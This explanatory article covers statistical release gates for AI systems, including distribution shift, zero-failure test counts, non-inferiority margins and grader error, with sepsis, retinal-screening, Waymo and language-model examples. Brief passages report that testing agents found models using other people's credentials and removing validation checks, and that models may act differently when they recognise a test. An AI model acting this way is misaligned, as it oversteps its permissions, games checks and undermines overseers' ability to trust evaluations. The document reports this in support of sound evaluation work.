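# Testing AI systems under changed conditions to decide on their release

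## What a release gate is, and why ordinary test scores are not enough

A release gate is a rule, fixed in advance, that sets which test results allow an AI system to go into use. Hospitals need one before they rely on a model that predicts sepsis, manufacturers before they let software control a production line, and developers of language models (programs that write text in answer to a request, called a prompt) before they release a new version to the public. In each case someone has to decide before seeing the system in use, based on tests run under other conditions, such as with last year's patients, a different hospital's scanners, or questions a researcher made up. OpenAI, the developer of the GPT models, explains in a post on how it measures alignment (whether a model behaves as intended) that developers rely on proxies because nobody can place a model in every situation it might meet.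 A test score is one proxy, and it can be a poor one even when it is calculated correctly.

### The two errors

A gate can pass a system that does not meet the requirement or reject one that does. Pollanen (2026) points out in *The Price of Correlated Tests* that the common rule that a model must pass every test guards against only the first error. Suppose that each test wrongly fails a good model 5% of the time and that the tests err independently. A good model then has a 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, chance of passing all 20 tests, so the gate rejects nearly two-thirds of good models. In Pollanen's example, each test also passes a bad model 30% of the time, and there are 100 bad candidates for every good one. Requiring only 15 passes out of 20 would keep almost every good model, and more than 99% of the models that passed the gate would still be good.

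These figures are calculated from stated inputs, not measured in real release pipelines, and they depend heavily on the assumption that the tests are independent. If the tests tend to miss the same flaws (a correlation of 0.3 in Pollanen's model), only about 86% of models are good even among those that pass all 20. The argument also doesn't justify waiving a safety requirement. Counting passes makes sense when the tests are noisy measures of a single requirement, and Pollanen uses a separate check for anything that is mandatory in its own right.

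A release gate can avoid every false release by never releasing anything. *When Should an AI Workflow Release?* (2026) makes this point about single answers rather than whole models, and its experiments measure the trade-off between releasing wrong answers and withholding correct ones. At a strict setting, one release rule released no answers on tasks that the system could not solve and answered 77% of the tasks that it could. A looser setting raised the 77% to 99%, but it also released answers on 6.7% of the unsolvable tasks. Which setting is better depends on how harmful a wrong answer is compared with a missing one, which cannot be determined from the test data.

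People who already know the results will be tempted to set the thresholds for release in their own favour. *EnterpriseVal* (2026), a proposed scheme for generative AI in companies, therefore requires the business owner, the model's owner and the risk department to agree on the thresholds before anyone sees the results. If a result is inconclusive, the scheme calls for more samples instead of a verdict.

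### What exactly is under test

A policy is the rule by which a system chooses an action or an answer in a given situation. *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) describes a policy derived from the records of patients whose blood pressure had collapsed through infection and who were already receiving the drug norepinephrine. Every hour, the policy takes in vital signs, laboratory values and current doses, and outputs whether to start a second drug, vasopressin. In records from other hospitals, it would have given vasopressin to 87% of patients, while clinicians gave it to 31%. Patients whose treatment happened to match the policy had lower odds of dying (an adjusted odds ratio of 0.81), but this evidence comes from old records, not from a trial in which the policy guided care.

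A language model is a policy too. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, treat the prompt x as the situation and the response y as the action, so the policy π(y|x) is the probability that the model gives response y to prompt x. Because the response is probabilistic, a model that answers a prompt well once may answer the same prompt badly the next time.

A filter is a separate component that screens requests, answers or actions and can block them. *Clinical validation of artificial intelligence algorithms* describes an eye-screening system that first checks the quality of every retinal photograph. Only the images that pass reach the networks that look for disease. In a language-model service, a filter is often a second model that reads each request or draft answer and blocks content such as instructions for making a weapon.

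The test should cover the policy together with its filters, because the filters change what users get. *Barriers and Enablers Influencing the Implementation of Artificial Intelligence for Diabetic Retinopathy* reviews retinal screening in practice and reports that between 3% and 24% of images were ungradable. In one study the algorithm rejected 36% of images, while an ophthalmologist rejected only 16%. A disease classifier tested only on the accepted images may look excellent while a third of patients go home without a result. The screening tool in *Improving diabetic retinopathy screening using artificial intelligence* uses one network to assess gradability, another to detect disease, and software that combines their outputs into a single proposal for the clinic, so the test should score that proposal. The safety theorem in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) likewise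 covers a predictor with a guardrail, not the predictor alone.

*Position* (2026), a paper on AI-generated child sexual abuse material, observes that most safety assessments look at individual models and that ways of assessing complex systems are lacking. But OpenAI notes that safeguards which block an action also limit what testers can learn about how the model would have acted without them, so a developer needs results for the individual parts as well as the whole system.

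The people using a system can matter as much as its filters. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee, 2026) argues that a successful trial of AI-assisted diagnosis supports only the combination of model, clinicians and workflow that was tested. It cites an experiment by Bean and colleagues with 1,298 participants and ten medical scenarios. The language models did well when tested alone, but participants who used them identified the relevant conditions less accurately than those who relied on their usual resources.

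### Three kinds of distribution shift

Distribution shift is a difference between the cases a system was built or tested on and the cases it is used on. X stands for the inputs, such as a patient's measurements, and Y for the correct answer, such as whether the patient has the disease. *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (Butler, Riley and colleagues, 2026) gives clinical examples of the standard kinds of shift.

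- **Covariate shift.** The mix of inputs, P(X), changes while the link between input and correct answer, P(Y|X), stays the same. A model built on younger patients meets an older population.
- **Prevalence shift** (also "label shift"). The share of cases with the outcome, P(Y), changes while the disease looks the same in those who have it. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025) uses the example of a classifier trained when a disease was rare and then used in an outbreak.
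- **Concept shift.** The link between input and correct answer itself changes. When doctors replaced the Sepsis-2 criteria with Sepsis-3, the definition moved from signs of inflammation to signs of organ dysfunction, so a patient with exactly the same measurements could receive a different label.

Prevalence shift changes how often a positive result is correct, even when the test itself stays the same. Take a test that detects 90% of the sick and wrongly flags 5% of the healthy. If 2% of patients are sick, about 27% of its positive results are correct; if 20% are sick, about 82% are. Because this effect comes entirely from the change in prevalence, it can be corrected by calculation, and *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) lists methods that avoid full retraining, each with its own assumptions. In practice, though, prevalence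 rarely changes alone. According to Butler and colleagues, mixed shifts are more common than not in health care.

### One model, two error rates

Let P be the distribution of cases in the test and Q the distribution in use. A loss function ℓ assigns a cost to each prediction; in the simplest version a wrong answer costs 1 and a right answer 0. The expected loss of a model f is its average cost over a distribution:

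Loss under P = E_P[ℓ(f(X), Y)]

Loss under Q = E_Q[ℓ(f(X), Y)]

An ordinary test score estimates the first quantity. The release decision needs the second. Consider a model that errs on 2% of cases in group A and 10% of cases in group B:

| | Group A | Group B | Overall error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate of the model | 2% | 10% | |
| Share of cases in the test (P) | 90% | 10% | 2.8% |
| Share of cases in use (Q) | 50% | 50% | 6% |

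The overall rate more than doubles, although the model performs exactly as before in each group. The model would have passed a gate with a limit of 3%.

This is covariate shift, and reweighting repairs it. Each test case counts in proportion to how much more common its kind is in use than in the test:

Loss under Q = E_P[(q(X)/p(X)) · ℓ(f(X), Y)]

where p(X) and q(X) are the frequencies of input X under P and Q. With 1,000 test cases, group A supplies 900 cases with 18 errors and group B supplies 100 cases with 10 errors. The weights are 0.5/0.9 for group A and 0.5/0.1 for group B, so the 18 errors count as 10 and the 10 errors count as 50. That makes 60 in 1,000, the correct 6%. But ten observed errors now carry five-sixths of the result, which is much less evidence than "1,000 cases" suggests. If the test had contained nobody from group B, no weight could have helped.

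Now suppose the new site also uses different equipment, and the error rate in group B rises there to 20%. The true error rate in use is then 11%, but reweighting still gives an estimate of 6%, because all the errors it reweights come from the old equipment. Butler and colleagues tell a similar fictional story, in which a sepsis model fails at a second hospital and importance weighting barely improves its performance. The two hospitals' monitors recorded the same patient differently, and the remedy was to calibrate the measurements.

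This is awkward for a gate because the evaluator cannot tell from the available data which situation holds. Ulichney and Coston (2026), in *Beyond the Training Distribution*, study how to estimate a model's loss at a new site from labelled cases at the old site and unlabelled cases at the new one. They state that such data cannot directly test the assumption that the link between input and outcome is the same at both sites. When they broke this assumption in simulations, every estimator they compared, including their own, became more and more biased. The evaluator therefore has to justify the assumption with knowledge of the two sites or with outcomes collected at the new one.

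A score can also mislead by measuring the wrong quantity. *Deployment-complete benchmarking* (2026) used a materials-science dataset to compare the model with the best benchmark score against a procedure that acted only when the evidence was sufficient for a decision and otherwise ordered another measurement. On a representative split of the data, the model made 613 false decisions about an electronic property of the materials, and the procedure made none. Choosing a model by evidence about the decision itself, instead of by benchmark score, also led to a different choice in all 50 splits. Much of the gain came from extra measurement, since a conservative version of the procedure could decide only 0.66% of candidates without it. Whether the extra measurement is worthwhile depends again on how serious an error would be.

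### When nobody can write down Q

So far we have assumed that Q is known. An eye clinic can estimate it closely by counting its patients, but a general-purpose chatbot has no comparable register. Liu and colleagues define the goal of training as maximizing the average reward over prompts drawn from a distribution ρ, and many methods treat those prompts as independent of one another. This is mathematically sound, but the notation makes it easy to overlook that a chatbot has no register from which to estimate ρ.

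Mukundan and colleagues reply that defining a distribution over all possible inputs does not show that future conversations will follow it. What a user types next depends on the model's last answer, the interface and the task, so past conversations alone cannot identify the process that will produce later ones. A new model may even change its own Q if its abilities attract different requests. They conclude that a benchmark average cannot be defended as a guarantee when nobody can justify the link between test data and future use.

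Their conclusion leaves room for testing. In a bounded workflow, such as drafting discharge letters in one hospital, developers may be able to defend their choice of test distribution. Elsewhere, tests on chosen scenarios support narrower claims that state which tasks, populations, languages, tools and model versions they cover. Developers with many users can also have the new model continue real past conversations, as OpenAI does. This partly answers the objection because the test uses requests people really made, but it gives little evidence about users and uses that have yet to appear.

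Any such test needs a grader, the person or model that labels each output as acceptable or not. The grader's mistakes affect the measured error rate. If the true error rate is 5% and the grader catches four in five bad answers with no false alarms, the measured rate will be 4%.

Developers supplement samples of ordinary use with red-teaming, in which people or programs deliberately try to make a system fail. Mukundan and colleagues discuss a physician-led exercise by Draelos and colleagues in which four chatbots answered 222 medical questions. Depending on the chatbot, between 5% and 13% of the answers were unsafe. The exercise shows that the chatbots can give dangerous advice, but it does not estimate how often patients receive such advice in routine use. OpenAI has automated part of the search for failures with "auditor agents", programs that alter a task and use the model's response to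 adapt their next attempt. These agents have found models using other people's credentials and removing validation checks that blocked their progress.

Language models may also show evaluation awareness, meaning that they recognise they are being tested, and may behave differently as a result. In one OpenAI study, models prone to reasoning about the test respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable test cases, the reverse of the usual worry that models behave better under test. Reweighting does not correct the gap in either direction. If every test case carries some sign of being a test and no real case does, the test and real distributions do not overlap on the feature that drives the behaviour.

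### From claim to revision

Developers usually publish a model's test results in a document called a system card. The cards for GPT-6.2 cover, for example, whether agents bypass explicit denials, exceed their permissions or hide from users what kept them from finishing a task. A reader can know all these results without knowing whether the model is fit for a particular job. Judging that requires a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Mukundan and colleagues propose a similar argument, the "Validity Case", for AI systems that affect people's rights or opportunities. They warn that completing a checklist cannot establish that the evidence supports the claim. They acknowledge that their proposal has not yet been tested empirically.

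The institution first states what the system is meant to do, for whom, in which setting and with what role in clinical decisions. It then chooses tests that bear on that claim and, where feasible, sets the standard of evidence before running them. The release decision follows from the results and may approve less than was requested. For example, evidence that a system can draft messages for a clinician to review does not support letting it give advice without a clinician. After release, the institution monitors whether the conditions behind the decision still hold. It should record from the start what would trigger a revision, such as a new model version, a new patient population or a changed workflow, and name the person who can suspend use.

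## Setting the claim, the pass mark and the number of tests

An institution can work out how many tests it needs only once it has a claim that the tests could prove wrong. "The assistant is safe" is too vague. A hospital could instead claim that at most 1 in 10,000 drafts contains a medication error capable of causing serious harm when its nurses use version 3 of an assistant, with the filter switched on, to draft English replies to adult patients. Testing 30,000 drafts could refute this claim, and its wording makes clear that it does not cover children, replies in Spanish or version 4.

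In *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*, Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) warn against starting from the available data instead of from the claim. Their example is California's disengagement reports, in which companies testing driverless cars listed each time the automated system stopped driving or a person took over. The reports cannot rank the companies by safety because each company chose its own routes and vehicles, so a low count may reflect an easy route.

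### Writing the claim

| Part of the claim | Hospital example |
|---|---|
| System | Version 3 with its filter |
| Use and users | Nurses draft replies and read each one before sending it |
| Places and conditions | One hospital, adult patients, messages in English |
| Failure | A medication error that two pharmacists judge capable of serious harm |
| Tolerated rate | 1 in 10,000 drafts, with 95% confidence |
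| Comparison | Version 2 on the same messages |
| Consequences | Full release, narrower release or no release, each tied to a result |

An automated driving system's operational design domain is the set of conditions in which it is meant to operate, such as geography, road type, weather and traffic. Lin and colleagues treat the domain as part of the claim, so a wider domain needs more evidence. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, compares its cars with human drivers only on surface streets in cities where it operates. Those cities get little snow, so the comparison does not support a claim about driving in snow. A written domain also lets an operator withdraw part of a service. In May 2026 Waymo paused freeway driving in Phoenix and other cities to improve how its cars handle construction sites, according to *Data*, a news report on Waymo's Phoenix crash record.

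The definition of a failure has to include the unit of counting. Waymo points out that in 2022 US police reports recorded 1.9 crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles, because many crashes involve more than one vehicle. A company that counts its own crashed cars should compare its rate with the second figure, because a fleet exactly as safe as the average driver would look almost twice as dangerous if compared with the first.

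The hospital can choose the tolerated rate by multiplying possible rates by the number of drafts it expects. At 200,000 drafts a year, a rate of 1 in 10,000 means 20 dangerous drafts a year before nurses catch any. The link between a test result and eventual harm is less direct for safeguards against deliberate misuse. *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, describes a worked example in which testers estimate the effort needed to get around a model's safeguards. A second model then estimates how far that effort would deter real misuse, so a threshold on the test corresponds to a level of risk. Some developers' frameworks set thresholds on what a model can do instead of how often it fails. Where errors vary in size, the pass mark may limit a high quantile of the error.

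The last row of the table is easy to leave blank. Mukundan and colleagues ask institutions to specify what follows when the evidence does not support the claim: a narrower use, more evidence, withdrawal of the claim, or a review of decisions already made. The hospital might decide to release the system if there is at most one failure, try it on a single ward where pharmacists check every draft if there are two or three, and not release it if there are more. It should also say what makes a test invalid, such as a grader that misses too many known errors, and run a new test before deciding if that happens.

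The team has to settle all of this before the first test because the error rates calculated below apply only to a rule fixed in advance. Suppose the tests produce two failures, the rule allows one, and the team then notices that one of the failures concerned a 17-year-old. Excluding it may be right, since the claim covers adults. But nobody would have looked for a reason to exclude a case that the system had handled well. The team can avoid this problem by settling the exclusions beforehand and applying them without knowing the outcomes. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, asks developers to register in advance the harm categories, the rates they want to detect, the sampling plan and the decision criteria. Lin and colleagues add that exposure and operating conditions may be impossible to reconstruct later if nobody arranges to record them from the start.

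### The zero-failure rule

Let p be the highest failure rate that the institution will tolerate. If test cases are independent and each fails with probability p, the chance of seeing no failure in n tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. The institution wants a system at this limit to pass no more than 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

Taking logarithms and dividing by ln(1 − p), which is negative and so reverses the inequality, gives

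n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

The approximation works because ln(0.05) is about −3 and, for small p, ln(1 − p) is about −p. For p = 1 in 10,000 the exact formula gives 29,956 tests without a failure. Conversely, n tests without a failure put an upper limit of about 3/n on the failure rate, which statisticians call the rule of three. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) traces such bounds to Clopper and Pearson in 1934 and to Hanley and Lippman-Hand in 1983. For the same reason, *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) warns against estimating the probability of an unobserved failure as zero.

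The 95% is how often the rule fails a system exactly at the limit, not the probability that a particular system is acceptable. Suppose there are ten candidates exactly at the limit for every one that is ten times safer. A candidate at the limit passes 5% of the time and a safer one 74% of the time, so only about 60% of the systems that pass are the safer kind.

A rule that allows no failures can reject a system that is safe enough. A system that fails once in 100,000 cases, ten times safer than required, still has a 26% chance of failing at least once in 29,956 tests. Testers can reduce this risk by allowing a failure or two and running more tests, choosing n so that a system at the limit still passes only 5% of the time.

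| Failures allowed | Tests needed | Chance of rejecting a system ten times safer than required | Chance of rejecting a system twice as safe as required |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29,956 | 26% | 78% |
| 1 | about 47,400 | 8% | 69% |
| 2 | about 63,000 | 3% | 61% |

Allowing one failure cuts wrongful rejection of the very safe system from 26% to about 8%, but requires over 50% more tests. It does little for a system only twice as safe as required. *Practical Boundary Degeneracy and Reverse-Martingale Limits in Sequential Binary Models* (2026) gives the same result for a limit of 1%, where a system with a true failure rate of 0.5% passes a zero-failure test only 22% of the time. A developer therefore needs a realistic idea of the system's true failure rate before choosing a test design. If that rate is close to the limit, the developer should expect either a very large test or a rejection.

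Looser limits need far fewer tests. *CORE-RL* (2026), which evaluates control policies in simulation, lists the number of runs needed to show a failure rate below 5% with 90% confidence: 45 if none fails, 77 if one does and 105 if two do. Many public test sets for language models fall between these extremes in size. Kaur calculates that a model that fails on 1% of requests would get through AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful requests, without a failure only 0.5% of the time, while a model that fails on 0.1% would do so 59% of the time. A clean run on AdvBench is therefore strong evidence against a failure rate of 1% but almost none against a rate of 0.1%. It supports an upper limit of 0.57% on the failure rate, or about 1 in 174.

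The 95% level is a convention, and Kaur offers a way to derive the standard of evidence from the losses that wrong decisions would cause. Let L be the loss from releasing an unsafe model divided by the loss from an unnecessary delay, and let O be the odds, before testing, that the model is unsafe. Release is worthwhile only if the test result multiplies those odds by 1/(L × O) or less. With L = 100 and even odds, a clean result has to cut the odds by a factor of 100. If "unsafe" means a rate of 1 in 10,000 and "safe" means half that, this takes 92,097 clean tests, whereas 29,956 would cut the odds by a factor of only about 4.5. The number of tests depends heavily on the gap between the two rates, and L and O are themselves judgments. But people have to state those judgments to do the calculation, whereas they can claim 95% confidence without stating them.

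### The RAND calculation, then and now

The best-known use of the zero-failure rule is in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for RAND, an American research organisation. Treating each mile as a test, they calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel without a death to show that they cause no more deaths per mile than human drivers. Human drivers then caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, and the answer was 275 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour, would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

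Showing that the cars were better than human drivers was harder. If their death rate was 20% below the human one, the fleet would have to drive about 5 billion miles to show this with 95% confidence, and even then it would have only a 50% chance of succeeding. Raising that chance to 80% would take more than 11 billion miles. Testing for less severe outcomes was feasible, since 3.9 million miles without a reported injury would be enough for that category. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not establish before release that the cars were safe enough in terms of deaths.

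Peter Ladkin, a safety engineer, complained that the report mentions neither Butler and Finelli nor Littlewood and Strigini, who had made the same argument in aerospace decades earlier. In the same exchange, Phil Koopman called the report dated and pointed to later work on the limits of such calculations. Ladkin (2025) reproduces the exchange in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*.

When Kalra and Paddock wrote, Google's fleet had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode. Waymo, which grew out of that project, reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, almost exactly the RAND figure. Those miles do not complete the RAND test. *Data* describes a crash in September 2025 in which a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car, fell, and died after another car hit him. Whether this counts as a failure depends on the claim being tested; Waymo's own comparisons count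 crashes regardless of fault. If it counts and is the only failure, the one-failure rule would require about 435 million miles. RAND's death rate also covers all American roads, including freeways. Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus* notes that Waymo has not yet driven enough miles to analyse fatal crashes separately.

Waymo's evidence concerns more frequent events. The company reports that its cars had 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers would have had in the same places. These figures come from a service already open to passengers, so they do not overturn RAND's conclusion about testing before release. Waymo also says that the comparison does not determine whether a new version is "safe enough", which it decides separately before each release.

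For some software, a proof can reduce the number of test runs needed. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) calculates that showing a failure rate below one in a billion by sampling alone takes about three billion runs without a failure. If a proof covers all but a fraction w of the cases met in use, testers need to sample only that fraction, and the number of runs is multiplied by w. A proof covering 99% of cases would reduce it to about 30 million. Such a proof requires a precise definition of correct behaviour, which rarely exists for medical replies in ordinary language.

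### An absolute mark or a comparison with the previous version

Every pass mark so far has been absolute, requiring the failure rate to be below a stated number. Developers who update a system often ask instead whether the new version is no worse than the old one. No finite test can prove that two failure rates are exactly equal, so they choose a margin and test for non-inferiority. The new version passes if the upper confidence limit on the difference in failure rates, new minus old, is below the margin.

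Suppose the old version fails on 1% of cases and the margin is half a percentage point. With about 4,900 cases per version, a new version that is equally good has an 80% chance of passing, and one that is worse by the full margin has a 5% chance. Running both versions on the same cases usually reduces the number needed, because cases that are hard for both no longer add noise to the difference. Showing with 95% confidence that a single system fails on less than 1% of cases takes only 299 cases, if it fails none of them.

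A finding of "no significant difference" cannot replace a non-inferiority test. Kaur estimates that a comparison on 520 requests per model has only a 23% chance of detecting the difference between failure rates of 1% and 0.5%. A team that approved new versions whenever such a comparison found no significant difference would accept a doubling of the failure rate from 0.5% to 1% more than three times out of four. A non-inferiority test requires evidence that the new version is not worse by more than a set margin, so testing too few requests leads to rejection instead of approval.

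Its weakness appears over several releases. In the design above, a version that is worse by a tenth of a percentage point passes about 62% of the time. If that version becomes the standard for the next comparison, its successor can be slightly worse again, and ten such steps take the failure rate from 1% to 2% without any single release looking alarming. The remedy is to keep a fixed reference version, or at least its results on a preserved set of cases, and to add an absolute ceiling on the failure rate. The tenth version would almost certainly fail a comparison with the original.

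When an AI system is compared with people, the standard itself can improve. Kalra and Paddock noted that American road deaths fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013. They also regarded the human rate as an estimate, which adds uncertainty and so requires more test miles. Non-inferiority, which means being no worse than the existing system, makes most sense where withholding an improvement would do harm and the existing system is known to be acceptable, because being no worse than an unproven system proves little.

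### Floors for subgroups

An overall rate can hide a group for which the system works badly, so a gate may set a floor, a minimum standard that each important group must meet separately. Clubic reports a study of Waymo by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by American insurers. In 50 million miles driven between 2021 and 2024, Waymo's cars crashed 68% less often than human drivers overall but 4% more often in Austin. A small excess in one city may be due to chance, so a floor has to state how much evidence each group needs before the results are in, or the team will argue about it afterwards.

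The rule of three shows how weak the evidence for a subgroup can be. Waymo's figures through June 2026 include no crash causing serious injury or death in the Atlanta area, which the company presents as 100% below the human benchmark of 0.22 per million miles. But its cars had driven only 8.6 million miles there, so the upper limit on the crash rate is about 0.35, above the benchmark. A fleet exactly as safe as human drivers would have had about a 15% chance of having no such crash over that distance. In Los Angeles, the cars had driven 67 million miles without such a crash. The upper limit there is about 0.045 against a benchmark of 0.15, which is good evidence that the cars have fewer of these crashes than human drivers.

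Floors also require many tests. Showing a rate below 1 in 1,000 in each of ten languages takes 2,995 tests per language without a failure. A system ten times safer than that in every language has a 26% chance of missing the floor in any given language, and a 95% chance of missing it in at least one. Allowing two failures per language, with about 6,300 tests each, lowers the chance of missing at least one floor to 23%. An institution that cannot run that many tests can set floors for only the groups at greatest risk, or limit the release to the groups it has tested.

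### Many categories at once

The same problem arises with categories of harm. As in Pollanen's example, a good system that takes 20 independent tests, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm. Likewise, a developer who tests 20 unacceptable candidates, each with a 5% chance of passing, has a 64% chance of finding at least one that passes.

Whether to correct for this depends on the rule. If a system must pass every category, a system that is unacceptable in any one of them still has at most a 5% chance of release, so no correction against false release is needed. This rule does cause more false alarms, which the developer can reduce by running more tests per category and allowing a few failures. A correction is needed if one pass among many attempts is enough, or if the developer wants to publish 20 upper limits and state with 95% confidence that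 all of them hold. The simplest is Bonferroni's, which divides the permitted error by the number of categories or attempts. With 20 categories, the permitted error for each is 0.25%, and the number of tests required with no failures doubles from about 3/p to about 6/p.

*Random-Sign IBLTs* (2026), a paper on data structures, gives an example of a complete rule of this kind. Its criteria, fixed before sampling, cover 24 judgments, each at an error level of 0.05/24. A judgment passes if the upper confidence limit is no more than 1.1 times the target rate. Without the extra tenth, a method that exactly meets its target would almost never pass. An institution setting a safety limit should include such an allowance before it announces the limit, because with a target of 1 in 10,000 it actually tolerates a rate of 1.1 in 10,000.

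### Looking at the results more than once

Suppose the hospital plans 29,956 tests, sees one failure, and decides to continue to 47,400, where the rule allows one failure. Each rule on its own has a 5% chance of passing a system whose failure rate is exactly at the limit. Using both in turn gives the system a second chance and raises this to 7.6%, even if every result is reported honestly. A third attempt at 63,000 tests, with two failures allowed, raises it to 9.4%.

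The hospital can keep its 5% error limit by planning the looks and dividing the 5% between them. With 2.5% for each of two looks, the first would require about 36,900 clean tests. Other methods remain valid however often the tester looks. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* uses one and notes that it widens the limits somewhat but doesn't change how the number of tests grows as the target gets stricter. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) applies the idea to the probability that the next case will reveal a new kind of failure. Its rule limits the chance that testing stops before that probability has fallen below a chosen threshold.

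Under a zero-failure rule, a developer can safely stop testing after the first failure, because the system can no longer pass. A repaired version is a new system, so the tests its predecessor passed do not count towards its total. The developer should test it on more than the cases used to make the repair, since success on those shows little about others.

### Test cases that are not independent

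The formulas assume that cases are independent, but test writers often produce them in families, for instance by rewording one request 25 times. A model that refuses one version tends to refuse the others. The usual correction divides the number of cases by the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the size of a family and ρ is the correlation between results within it. In Kaur's example, 25 cases per family and a correlation of only 0.1 give a design effect of 3.4. The 29,956 tests would then provide about as much information as 8,800 independent ones, and the hospital would need roughly 102,000 to support its original claim. This correction is approximate, and Kaur recommends a statistical model that represents the dependence directly when a formal limit is needed.

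Repeated sampling raises the same question. According to Kaur, Anthropic's report on its model Claude 2 covered 328 prompts with five responses each, and four prompts had at least one response judged too harmful. The failure rate per prompt is 4 in 328. The rate per response would better reflect what users receive, but it cannot be worked out from these figures. Kaur counts a whole red-teaming campaign as one trial, so an expert who sends a hundred messages, each shaped by the last reply, has made one attempt. A hundred independent attempts would require starting afresh each time, with a different person or random seed.

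### Correcting for the grader's mistakes

Let r be the grader's recall and f its false-positive rate. The share of cases that it flags is

flagged rate = r × p + f × (1 − p)

If a system's true failure rate is 1 in 10,000 and the grader has a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the grader will flag a fraction 0.00009 + 0.00100 = 0.00109 of tests, about eleven times the true failure rate. In 29,956 tests it would raise about 33 flags, about 30 of them false. Even a system that never failed would get about 30 flags and miss the pass mark.

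Solving the equation for p gives the correction

p = (flagged rate − f) / (r − f)

The formula is exact, but when failures are rare, a small error in f can greatly change the result. If the hospital believes f is 0.1% when it is really 0.09%, the corrected rate is negative. To estimate f to within 0.001 of a percentage point, the hospital would need about 38 million answers known to be harmless.

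Having people check every flag is much easier. Reading 33 drafts removes the false positives, provided that the readers judge correctly, so the only remaining grading errors are the failures that the grader missed. If the grader's recall, the share of failures it catches, is 90%, the hospital observes failures at 0.9 times their true rate, and the zero-failure rule requires about 33,300 tests instead of 29,956. Recall is also an estimate. A grader that caught 90 of 100 known errors could plausibly have a true recall as low as 84%, so a cautious design would run about 36,000 tests. The known errors must also resemble the ones that the new system makes, which is hard to ensure when nobody has seen that system's errors yet.

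### The objection that the bound covers only the cases sampled

All these limits apply only to the distribution the test cases came from. Kaur argues that a clean result on test cases places no upper limit on failures in use unless something links the two. All the failures might lie in a region that users visit constantly but the test almost never samples, and more tests of the same kind would not help. Kaur also compared two public sets of harmful requests with 9,089 real user queries and found the test requests much more similar to one another than to the queries. This shows that the test requests differ from ordinary use, but not how far they are from the real attacks they are meant to resemble.

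The objection is correct, and the hospital can answer it by stating how it assumes use relates to the test and leaving a margin for the difference. Suppose it can justify assuming that no kind of message is more than three times as common in use as in the test, and that the system fails on each kind equally often in both. The weights q(X)/p(X) from the earlier reweighting formula are then never above 3, so the failure rate in use is at most three times the rate in the test. To support a claim of 1 in 10,000 in use, the hospital must show 1 in 30,000 in the test, which takes about 90,000 cases without a failure. If the difference between the two distributions is known, the stopping rule in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* can account for it directly.

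The factor of three comes from knowledge of the hospital, not from the tests, so it may be wrong or become wrong later. After release, the hospital can check the factor by comparing the mix of incoming messages with the test set, and check the failure rate itself by having pharmacists grade a sample of drafts. In AISI's example, the developer similarly keeps measuring risk during use, for instance by rewarding people who report ways around the safeguards, and uses the results to decide when to strengthen the safeguards or change the terms of release. Kalra and Paddock called for pilot studies and for regulations with scheduled reviews, because they expected uncertainty to remain when the first cars went on sale.

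## Testing a predictive model on new places, times and equipment

The hospital in the previous section had to assume how far its real messages would differ from its test messages. Developers of predictive models can often test part of such an assumption before release, because they have records from several hospitals, devices or years. They first list the changes they expect in use, then hold out whole groups of records that contain those changes. Next they alter some inputs. Finally, they run the model on live cases without letting anyone act on its output.

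### Listing the expected changes

| Expected change | Test before release | What the test cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| A new hospital | Hold out all records from some hospitals | Performance at hospitals unlike those in the records |
| New equipment | Hold out all recordings from some devices | Performance on devices that do not exist yet |
| New staff or users | Hold out all records made by some people | How people behave once they rely on the model |
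| The passage of time | Train on earlier years, test on later ones | Changes after the last record |
| New codes or units | Convert the same records and compare the outputs | Changes that nobody thought to simulate |
| A live data feed | Run a shadow trial | How staff respond to the output |

The list should also include the definition of the outcome, as a widely used sepsis model illustrates. Epic, a supplier of electronic health records, built a model that warns staff of sepsis, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. Wong, Otles and colleagues tested it on 38,455 hospitalizations of 27,697 patients at the University of Michigan in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021). Sepsis occurred in 7% of the hospitalizations. The usual measure of how well a model separates the sick from the healthy is the area under the receiver operating characteristic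 curve (AUROC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5. Epic's model reached 0.63, below the 0.76 to 0.83 in the company's documentation, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*.

At the alert threshold Michigan used, the model caught 33% of sepsis cases and raised no alert in 83% of the other hospitalizations, as Habib (2021) notes in a commentary. In round numbers, it caught 840 cases, missed 1,700 and raised 6,100 false alarms, or about eight alerts for every case it caught.

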